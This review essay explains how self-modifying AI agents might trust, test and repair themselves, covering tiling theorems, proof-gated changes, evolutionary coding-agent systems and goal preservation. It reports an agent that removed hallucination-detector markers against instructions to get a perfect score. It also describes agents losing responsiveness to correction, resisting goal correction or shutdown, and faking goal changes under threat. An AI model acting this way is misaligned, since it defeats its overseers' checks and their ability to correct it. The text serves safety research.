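### Proving that a proof will exist

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the obstacle to a small puzzle. Someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program's code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program should accept the chocolate and a broad range of successors, but every program in the chain of successors must also accept the chocolate.

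An obvious solution is a program that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y if T proves that Y is good, but this program can't accept itself. Here "good" means that Y takes the chocolate, as does every later program in any chain that starts with Y. To prove the program good, T would have to prove, for every Y, that if T proves Y good, then Y is good. Löb's theorem rules this out, because Y could be a program that refuses chocolate.

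*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) changes the definition:

X is good* if it takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is good*.

The new program accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good*. To accept itself, it has to prove that it accepts only successors that T proves are good*. This follows immediately from its acceptance rule. Löb's theorem doesn't block the proof because no step infers that a statement is true from the fact that T proves it.

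This makes the result weaker. To conclude that every later program really will take the chocolate, someone has to trust T's proofs, and the program hasn't justified that trust. The program also rejects some reasonable successors, such as one that accepts Y when T proves that T proves Y good*. Payor calls the method brittle and notes that someone else suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

The method also fails for goals like the one in the procrastination paradox. Suppose a program is good* if it presses the button, or if it hands over to a successor that T proves good*. Consider a program that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself. Let G be the claim that this program is good*. By the definition, G is true exactly when T proves G, so T proves □G → G. Löb's theorem then implies that T proves G, so the definition would certify a program that puts off its task forever.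 The method works for the chocolate because each program has to take the chocolate itself.

### Expected value instead of proof

An agent could instead choose whatever has the highest expected value, without demanding proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take this approach in *Understanding Trust*, and credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They ask which of an agent's properties "tile", repeating like tiles on a floor because the agent has no motive to change them over time.

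Ordinary ways of maximising expected value don't tile. Suppose a being that predicts an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays gains $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, it would have wanted to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

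Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, pays without any rewriting. It has two versions:

- UDT 1.0 responds to each observation with the action that has the highest expected utility according to the beliefs it held before making any observations.
- UDT 1.1 uses the same beliefs to choose a whole policy at once, which covers every observation it might make.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can behave differently when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing this is its second choice. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 presses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers each press separately. If it thinks the other press will be red with probability q, the expected payoff is 5q dollars for red and 10(1 − q) dollars for green,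 so it presses red when q is above 2/3.

### The tiling theorems

The theorem about UDT 1.1 assumes Policy Fairness, which means that the expected utility of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour. An environment may reward an agent for opening a vent, for example, but not for the way the agent reached that decision. Under this assumption, Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. The proof is short:

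1. Take any self-modifying policy. For example, the robot rewrites its planner at noon so that the planner will open the vent at 26 degrees.
2. Replace each self-modification with a pretence that looks the same from outside, and have the agent do by choice whatever the modification would have made it do. The robot goes through the motions of rewriting its planner, then opens the vent at 26 degrees anyway.
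3. The two policies have the same outward behaviour, so by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. Every self-modifying policy is therefore matched by an equally good policy without self-modification, so it can't be better than all of them.

The theorem allows ties, so an indifferent agent may still modify itself. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for another reason. A single calculation settles everything the agent will ever do, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

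UDT 1.0 makes its choices one at a time, which is more realistic, but the robot might want to turn itself into UDT 1.1 to avoid pressing the red button. The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore adds an assumption called Policy Coordination, which excludes the red-button case. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each action in that policy also looks at least as good as the action the agent would actually take. With both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, because the matching policy without self-modification always includes an action that looks at least as good.

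Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". The agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that the agent's decisions look good to the agent, not because of how it makes them.

Their third theorem is meant to fix this. The agent knows that its later choices will follow UDT 1.0 but not what they will be, as the Vingean principle requires. To allow for this, the theorem assumes that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation and can't force another self-modification, and that the agent's separate choices don't conflict. The most demanding assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, is that the agent expects at least as much value from "whatever turns out to be the best action" as it would if it had already identified that action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and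 they concede that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

They also point out that the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities, and that the known ways of handling these without contradiction aren't computable in practice. They call their results mathematical sketches and the limits on self-modification severe.

### Working parts and certain repairs

Two footnotes in *Understanding Trust* matter a great deal for agents that can break. One sets aside the details of the hardware, provided that it runs the software faithfully. In the other, Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics treats every self-modification as "absolutely sure to work", and say they aren't convinced that this is the best approach.

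Real modifications sometimes fail. If each has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that 100 all succeed is about 37%. A reader of Payor's post suggested allowing a small chance of failure that shrinks with each successor. If the chances were 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, even an endless chain would have about a 98% chance of never going wrong. Payor replied that the agent would still need a reason to trust the probabilities. The greenhouse robot's hardware is also a problem, because its memory chips don't become twice as reliable with each repair.

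The proof of the first theorem depends on working parts in a less obvious way. Step 2 assumes that the agent can choose to do whatever the modified agent would have done. But a robot whose planner reverses two digits whenever it copies a temperature can't choose to act like a robot whose planner doesn't, and a robot with a slow planner can't choose to think faster. The theorem covers agents that could already act just as well without self-modification.

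*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018), an earlier proof for agents that maximise expected utility, states a similar condition explicitly. Suppose an environment rewards an agent for doing a particular dance. The agent isn't sure of the steps, but another program knows them. If the agent can work out the other program's next move, it can copy it and keep its own way of making decisions. Otherwise, it has a reason to turn itself into the other program.

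A damaged agent is often in the second situation. The robot may have good evidence that its backup planner would grow better tomatoes, but be unable to work out what the planner would do without first installing it. It has a reason to repair itself because the condition for tiling has failed. The theorems may therefore explain why a sound agent would leave itself unchanged, but they don't show that a broken agent would want to become sound again.

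The 2018 proof has other weaknesses. It requires certain expectations to be exactly equal, but a logical inductor satisfies such equations only in the limit. It also fails if the agent ever tries actions just to learn from them. Finally, it assumes that the agent's present expectations agree with its later ones, even when both are conditional on some further claim. After readers questioned this assumption, the author became less confident that it holds as widely as the post had suggested.

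### Agents that learn to trust

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the most demanding assumption of the third theorem. Suppose the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly. No later step of the proof magnifies this error, so no self-modification can look better than the best alternative by more than ε. The paper also argues that, under further conditions, a learning agent's average error shrinks to zero.

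A low average error does not rule out rare disasters. If the robot made a serious mistake about self-modification on day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on, it would have made only six by day one million. Its average error would tend to zero, but the mistakes would never stop, and a single one could remove its ability to make later corrections.

Demski and colleagues hoped to combine updateless decision theory (UDT) with logical induction, the market-based method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and an updateless agent judges its actions by its original beliefs, so it would be committing to the judgements it made when it knew least. Demski and colleagues propose extra conditions that might solve this, but only as conjectures.

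Demski has since put decision theory aside for a more direct model of trust. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile from a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project with two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. The aim is to work out when the first should trust the second. Both update on what they learn in the ordinary way, which Demski considers closer to what happens in leading AI laboratories. The model also suits the greenhouse, where the robot might have to decide whether to trust a new planner whose calculations it can't follow.

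### Proofs about real software

Programmers already use proofs to control changes to working systems. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that can modify themselves only through a gate. Anyone, including a language model, can propose a change, but they have to supply a proof that the change meets the gate's conditions. A small program checks the proof, so nobody needs to trust the proposer.

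Amin's main example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules. In its language, `(+ 1 2)` means "add 1 and 2", but `(2 3 4)` originally has no useful meaning because 2 isn't an operation. One proposed change makes it mean "multiply 2, 3 and 4", giving 24. The gate accepts this change because it comes with a proof that it only extends the language, leaving existing results such as 1 + 2 = 3 intact. Another proposed change would double every numerical result. The gate rejects it because no such proof exists.

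The same condition could prevent a repair. If the original interpreter had a fault that made 1 + 2 equal 4, correcting it would change an existing result, so the gate would block the correction. In Amin's system, the gate's conditions can change, but only through another gate one level up. The program that checks the proofs stays fixed, so the system never has to prove that its own proofs are true.

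The theorem prover Milawa does replace its proof checker. Jared Davis designed it to start with a simple checker that accepts only very small steps of reasoning. Milawa uses this to verify a more powerful checker, switches to it, and repeats the process. At each stage it proves that

if the new checker accepts P, then the old checker could have proved P.

Löb's theorem allows this because the statement doesn't imply that P is true. For the same reason, if the first checker were unsound, its replacements could be too. In *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2015), Davis and Magnus Myreen therefore used a separate prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa proves only true statements. Their proof extends down to the machine code, but it relies on a mathematical model of the processor. Using HOL4 is similar to using T1 to justify trust in T0, since HOL4 has a stronger logic than Milawa.

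Proofs of this kind used to take years of expert work. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Amin argues that such verification is becoming practical, partly because language models can now propose a change and a proof together. If proofs become easy enough to produce, an agent could require them for many of its routine changes.

However, a proven property can be very narrow. For example, a proof might establish that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size, without showing that it gives the right answers.

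Suppose the greenhouse robot proves that a new planner always turns off the heater when the temperature reading is above 40 degrees. If the sensor reads five degrees low, the air can reach 45 with the heater still on. The proof will still be correct because the specification covers only the reading, even though the plants depend on the actual air temperature. A broken switch could also keep the heater running after the planner sent the command to turn it off. If someone had typed 60 instead of 40 in the specification, the robot could prove just as rigorously that the planner met it.

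Faults in the checker are easier to deal with. A flipped bit might turn "reject" into "accept", but a proof is a fixed text, so another program on another computer can check it again. Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it.

Many useful changes have no specification precise enough to support a proof. The robot may be able to prove that a planner obeys a rule about the heater, but not that using the planner will produce more tomatoes. The harvest depends on how plants respond to weather, and the robot has no complete set of axioms for either, so it has to try the planner to find out.

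## What can an agent learn by testing changes to itself?

The greenhouse robot can try out a new planner and keep it if the results are good. This lets it judge many changes that it couldn't judge by proof. But automatic tests also have limits, and better design can't remove all of them.

### A program that defeats its checker

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program for checking changes can always reach a decision while accepting every improvement and rejecting every other change.

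Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0. If it outputs anything else or never finishes, it scores 0. Let V be a checker that always reaches a decision, and let the current program p output 0, so that p scores 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own code, there is a program q that does the following:

1. Run V on the proposal to replace p with q.
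2. If V accepts the proposal, output 0.
3. If V rejects it, output 1.

If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and isn't an improvement. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement. V is therefore wrong about q in both cases.

In the greenhouse, q would be a planner that works out the checker's verdict and looks after the plants properly only if the verdict is "reject". The same proof covers any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as programs don't all score the same.

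Rice's theorem already implied that no such checker exists, but this proof also constructs, for any given checker, a proposal on which it fails. Moser and colleagues extend the proof to a seemingly easier task, in which the robot only has to find one improvement whenever its list of proposals contains one, rather than judge every proposal. No program that always finishes can guarantee this either, because the only good proposal on the list might be one that is good only if the robot doesn't choose it.

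A checker can easily avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. The original Gödel machine is close to the first extreme because it requires a proof that a change is an improvement. If its axioms are true, it accepts only improvements, but it misses infinitely many other improvements.

### Random and hidden checkers

A checker can't avoid the theorem by tossing coins to make its verdict harder for q to predict. Suppose a checker accepts each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and any other change with probability at most 1/3, and always finishes however the coins land. For any one proposal, it can then use only finitely many coin sequences. An ordinary program could try all of them, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the change if this is at least 1/2. That program would never make a mistake, which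 the theorem rules out, so the random checker can't exist either.

Hiding the checker's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists. A part that proposes many changes can also learn to predict the checker from its past verdicts. If the checker changes over time, some proposal still defeats it in each of its states. The theorem doesn't cover a checker that consults a person.

These worst-case results imply that no checker can be right about every possible proposal, but not that a checker will often be wrong.

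### A rising score and falling quality

An agent can regain a guarantee by limiting its tests. Suppose the robot considers at most 100 proposals, runs each for at most a million steps, and sets a similar limit on the time it takes to produce each one. It can then test them all and take the first that beats the current program within the limit. This search always finishes and finds a program with a better measured score if the list contains one. The program q no longer causes trouble, because the whole search takes more than a million steps and a candidate that simulates it runs out of time and scores 0.

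However, the guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which this score rises every time while true quality falls. For example, suppose the robot has six jobs, and the test allows one minute for each. The robot starts out doing all six jobs well but takes two minutes over each. Every change then makes one job quick and ruins another:

| Version | Quick and right | Slow and right | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
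|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The checker correctly measures a higher score each time, but by the end the robot does half its jobs wrong, because the harm falls outside the one-minute limit. This happens without any version trying to deceive the checker.

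Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit. A limit of three minutes per job would reveal the problem here, but some harm takes much longer to appear. A planner that slowly exhausts the soil could pass every test that lasts less than a season.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Several groups have built agents that rewrite their own code and use tests to decide which versions to build on. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools, such as a file editor. The agent can rewrite this program, but not the language model, the tests or the procedure that manages the search for better versions.

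Each round has four steps:

1. The search procedure picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts some coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and otherwise the system discards it.

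A new agent can therefore join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. The score only affects its chance of becoming a parent later. For an agent that solves a fraction a of its tasks and has n working children, this chance is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, compared with about 0.05 for one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight has also fallen to 0.05, so weaker agents are chosen for modification too. The system has no separate step for undoing a bad change, because it can go back to an older agent and modify that instead.

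Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One of the most useful changes was to the editing tool, which at first could only overwrite whole files and later could replace a chosen piece of text. Another was to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the gains is more informative than the final scores.

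The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50 tasks used during the search:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

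The archive helped because some good agents descended from poor ones. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 search tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, although the starting agent scored about 14% on both. A gap like this is expected when a system picks the highest of many scores. If 80 agents each attempt 60 tasks, with a 50% chance of solving each one, the best agent will typically score about 65% by luck. The robot should therefore test its chosen planner again on cases that weren't used to choose it.

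### Judging an agent by its descendants

The agent that scores best now may not produce the best successors. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured how well the scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine predict the best result among an agent's descendants. The correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

Their own system pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 8 of 40, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 28 of 40. A has the higher pass rate on its own, but the pooled rates are 28% for A and 64% for B, so the system is more likely to modify B. Such estimates correlated at 0.78 and 0.63 with the best result among the descendants, after the researchers excluded the test results that would have revealed the answer.

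The agents can rewrite their tools, instructions and control logic, but not the language model, the tests or the search rule. Every new agent joins the tree, and a bad change makes its branch less likely to get further attempts. The system tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that fails its first nine tasks. At the end it selects an agent by a cautious estimate of its success rate, so an agent is less likely to win because of a lucky score on a few tests.

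On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the success rate rose from 40.0% to 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine from the same starting point. The two results differ by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. The reduction in computing time is clearer, from the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231 processor-hours to 517. On Polyglot, the rate rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, compared with 27.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The agent from that run improved less on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, scoring 40.1% compared with its ancestor's 34.8%.

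Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew exactly how good each agent's descendants would turn out to be could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine. They assume that proofs use no resources, that only the final agent matters, and that the system can repeat any test under the same conditions. The last two assumptions suit a coding agent in a sealed test environment, but not a robot with one greenhouse, where every failed planner kills plants.

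The Success-Story Algorithm, a method from the 1990s, was designed for agents that learn as they go. At each checkpoint, the agent undoes recent changes that weren't followed by a higher long-term rate of reward, without needing to know what was wrong with them. But it can credit a change with a gain that has another cause. For example, an agent might keep a poor planner installed in March because its rewards rose as the days got longer.

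### Rewriting the part that makes improvements

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that suggests improvements is fixed. The agent can still become better at improving itself, because rewriting its code is a coding task like the ones in the tests. Getting better at work other than coding, such as growing tomatoes, doesn't make a robot better at rewriting its planner.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into a single program that can rewrite both. The language model and the tests stay fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing which agents to make new ones from is also fixed. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system adds new agents to an archive after testing them, and the search can return to an earlier agent if a change turns out badly.

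The system was not designed specifically for coding, but its gains on Polyglot were similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for training robots. The agents added a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed.

The researchers then used agents developed on paper review and robotics to produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that proposes changes rather than the part that does the task, which is good evidence that the system had learnt something general about making improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add that their results don't yet show improvement that keeps accelerating.

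### Changing the test as well

A fixed test eventually limits what an agent can learn, because the agent gets no credit for improvements that the test can't detect. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can improve its evaluators along with its agents.

The system divides the search into periods and freezes one evaluator during each, so that all the agents in a period face the same standard. Meanwhile, it develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on these examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, since comparing scores from different evaluators would be misleading. The known answers and the mechanism that runs the search never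 change.

On the software benchmark DeepSWE, the resulting coding agent passed 82.1% of the tasks held back from the search, compared with 75.0% for a system with fixed evaluators. The same language model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 68.8% in a standard coding program at the same low reasoning effort. On Polyglot, where the experiments used a different model, the new system scored 71.7% and the fixed-evaluator system 69.9%.

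The system also wrote scientific papers. A panel of AI agents accepted 40.5% of them, up from 21.8% with fixed evaluators, but the papers may only have become more convincing to AI. To stop its own reviewers from being too lenient, the system rewarded new ones for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted. The new reviewers became equally strict with AI and human authors, though some of the papers they learnt to reject may have been good. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge article about the project, the researchers stress that the work is preliminary.

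Of these systems, this one comes closest to being able to repair the greenhouse robot's daytime-only checker. A new checker that also considered the night could replace it, but only if the fixed examples included some from the night. The fault can therefore remain in the examples even when the system can replace the checker.

In the DeepSWE run, 83% of accepted changes altered code that the coding agent and its reviewer both used. Iacob and colleagues see this as an advantage because one change can improve both. But a mistake in that code could damage both at once, a common-cause fault.

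### Other recent systems

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, an agent that changes itself during a task by creating and revising its own tools.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares several other self-improving agents. The Self-Improving Coding Agent raised its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks from 17% to 53% over 15 edits to its own code. When Wang and colleagues ran the agent on SWE-bench with different models, it got stuck partway through because its requests had grown too long for the language model to read.

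A system called MASS goes further and retrains the language model itself. It then uses the new model to do the work, improve the system and evaluate the results, so a fault in the model can affect all three. Evo² trains only the model that proposes and interprets changes. The Evo² paper compares trained and untrained versions of this model while keeping the rest of the system the same, which directly tests whether an agent has become better at improving itself.

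If an agent tries 100 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, about five will pass. A method called SGM addresses this by dividing a fixed allowance for error among all the updates. For example, allowing each of the 100 changes a 0.05% chance would keep the probability of accepting even one useless change to at most 5%. However, the stricter test also misses more small but real improvements.

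Better test cases help too. A method called TeSearch looks for small sets of tests that detect when a revision has changed a program's behaviour. On one coding agent, its tests caught 59.9% of the revisions that changed behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the agent's existing tests. They also raised false alarms on 4.0% of harmless revisions.

### Gains that come from exploiting the test

A change can raise an agent's score by interfering with how the score is measured. Zhang and colleagues found an example when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a specific fault. When the language model's input was very long, its output sometimes described a tool run that had never happened and included a made-up result. To detect this, the researchers had the program add markers to the record whenever the model used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the result was made up.

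One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the code that added the markers, although it had been told not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector couldn't catch them without the markers. The best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that agents cheated more often when they could see it.

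A score can also become less reliable without such tampering. Pu and colleagues describe a study in which AI code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse. In another case, a program generated tasks and a second program solved them, and the two increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

Some gains are real but come from making more attempts, which gives an agent more chances to find a good answer even if its method hasn't improved. Pu and colleagues report that the advantage of evolving agent programs over simple search can disappear when both have the same budget. Researchers can't detect this from the archive or the pooled scores in the earlier systems, so they need a separate comparison in which both methods have the same budget.

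Corrupted test data can also do lasting harm. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that when self-modifying coding agents picked up faults from such data, the faults often persisted in later versions, even after further rounds on clean data. An archive of earlier agents makes recovery possible, but the system still has to find out which of them are free of the fault.

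### Performance now and correction later

An agent that chooses changes for their immediate results may gradually lose its ability to learn from correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* calls this the utility–learning tension. Performance tests usually don't measure how well an agent responds to correction, so a change that makes it less responsive can pass them. If corrections sometimes lower the score, such a change may even look like an improvement.

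This can happen when the agent gives corrections less weight. Suppose each correction removes half of the remaining error in the robot's estimate of the right temperature. Five corrections then remove about 97% of the error. If a change to the learning rule makes each correction remove only 1% of the remaining error, five corrections remove about 5%. The robot would still update its estimate after every correction, but only slightly.

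A very flexible agent may also treat each correction as an exception. If the owner tells the robot on a Monday not to open the vents during spraying, it might learn to keep them shut on Mondays instead of during spraying. Third, the agent might change how it accepts edits, and then reject those that would make it easier to correct.

The experimental evidence for the tension is weak so far. In the paper's small study, one program stopped training at a fixed limit and another continued to more than twice that amount. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. Both then received the same batch of corrections, which improved accuracy on new cases by 0.50 percentage points for the program that had stopped and 0.44 for the other, a gain 11.8% smaller. But the reported spread in these gains was about 0.4 points, several times the difference between them. Neither program modified itself,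 so the study illustrates how the problem could arise but doesn't show that it does in self-modifying agents.

The proposed remedy is to accept a change only if it keeps or improves performance and leaves the agent's ability to learn from correction above some minimum. The robot could check the second condition by teaching a copy of itself a new rule from 20 examples, then testing whether the copy follows the rule in cases it hasn't seen.

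The Darwin Gödel Machine has a crude version of this second test, since it discards agents that can no longer edit code, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours agents whose descendants do well. But both measure the ability to improve at the benchmark, and an agent could keep that ability while learning to ignore its owner. The agents' language models don't change, which removes one way of losing the ability to learn, but an agent could still rewrite its instructions so that corrections have less effect.

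### Repair or trial and selection?

These systems try, at least partly, to diagnose their failures. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model reads the log of a failed task and suggests what to improve. But the system doesn't check whether the suggested weakness caused the failure. To do that, it would have to change the suspected part, keep everything else the same and repeat the task. Pu and colleagues recommend this kind of test because judgements about which step went wrong often don't identify the one that affected the result.

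The results suggest that selection matters more than diagnosis. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine diagnosed failures but always modified the latest working agent, instead of using scores to choose one. It gained only three percentage points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, whereas the full system gained 30 and 24. Even in the full system, only 51.3% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still do basic code editing. The diagnoses may still have been useful, since random edits would probably have broken far more agents, but the researchers didn't test the system without diagnosis.

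Most of the successful changes were new designs, such as the better editing tool, rather than repairs to a part that had stopped working. When a change broke something, the system went back to an older agent without diagnosing the cause. The clearest attempt to repair a known fault was the work on invented tool results. People had already identified that fault and built a detector for it, and the only perfect score came from disabling the detector.

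Trial and selection also needs many spare copies and a safe place to test them. The greenhouse robot could test a thousand planners in simulation, but the simulation would run on the robot's world-model, which leaves out the moths. Every planner could pass and still open the vents on nights the moths are flying.

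## Would an agent repair a fault in its own goals?

The greenhouse robot tests a new planner by checking the results against its goal record. It has no other standard for judging a change to the goal record itself, so a robot whose target has flipped from 22 degrees to 54 would reject a return to 22.

### The case for preserving goals

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. One of these is to preserve their goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions pursue it too, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to protect that goal from change.

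Such an agent would still repair some faults in its goals. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers and has to decide how much each game matters. Similarly, a greenhouse robot told to keep the plants warm and save power has a reason to work out how much power it should use to protect a plant. Weighing its goals this way makes them more precise without replacing them.

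*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the argument for preserving goals on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This may show that giving up a goal isn't irrational. But a robot that compares possible futures by its present goal does so before the change, so it will still reject the change.

### Three conditions for keeping a goal

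Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this happens. At each step, an agent in their model chooses an action and also chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, multiplying a score k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a number below 1. Their theorem has three main conditions:

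1. The agent foresees how a self-modification will change its later actions.
2. It judges those actions by the utility function it has now.
3. It always chooses the best action by that standard.

Under these conditions, every later version of the agent acts as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. If a possible successor would do worse, the agent foresees this, counts it as a loss and chooses a different successor. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

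For example, suppose the greenhouse robot scores 1 for each day at the right temperature and 0 for any other day, with γ = 0.9. It gets the temperature right on 80% of days, so its expected total is 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 8. It considers switching to a utility function that gives every day a score of 1. If it switched, it would have no reason to do anything from tomorrow, and the temperature would be right by luck on 30% of days.

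| Agent | Total if it keeps its goal | Total if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all three conditions | 8 | 3.5 |
| Doesn't foresee its later actions | 8 | 8 |
| Judges by its later utility function | 8 | 10 |

The first agent expects 0.8 today and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from then on, so it keeps its goal.

The second agent, which Everitt and colleagues call ignorant, assumes that it will go on tending the plants whatever it does to itself. It has no reason to make or avoid the switch, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues point out that agents designed as if they stood outside their environment, such as AIXI, are typically ignorant in this sense.

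The third agent, which they call hedonistic, prefers to switch. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility function to 1 for every outcome. At worst, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which makes it hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone shuts it down.

The theorem also assumes that the environment doesn't respond to the self-modification. Yudkowsky describes a case where someone threatens to destroy an AI unless it changes its goals. Changing them may then serve its present goals better than refusing, although pretending to change them would serve them better still.

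The theorem is also limited to situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a successor may behave badly in situations it should never reach. A fault that made the planner choose an action it would normally reject could put the robot in such a situation.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem implies that an agent will preserve a bad goal as firmly as a good one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. The agent may also remove its habit of exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility by its current estimates.

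### Small mistakes in choosing a successor

No agent made of real parts can always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, therefore weakened the third condition. Their agent may make choices whose expected total falls short of the best by up to ε. They prove that by step t, its expected future total may have fallen below what the original version would get from that point by as much as

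min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the most any agent could lose. The first term grows because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε today may accept a much larger loss later.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, a thousandth of the maximum total of 10. The possible loss reaches about 0.1 after 22 days and the full 10 after 66. The robot could therefore approve a successor today that will stop looking after the plants in ten weeks. With the same tolerance, it could also accept a successor that fails completely in a situation with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring.

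This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate this much. Knowing that it makes these mistakes may not help the agent, since its reasoning about them can be wrong by the same amount. The loss matters less to someone who really values the future as little as the agent does, but designers often include discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

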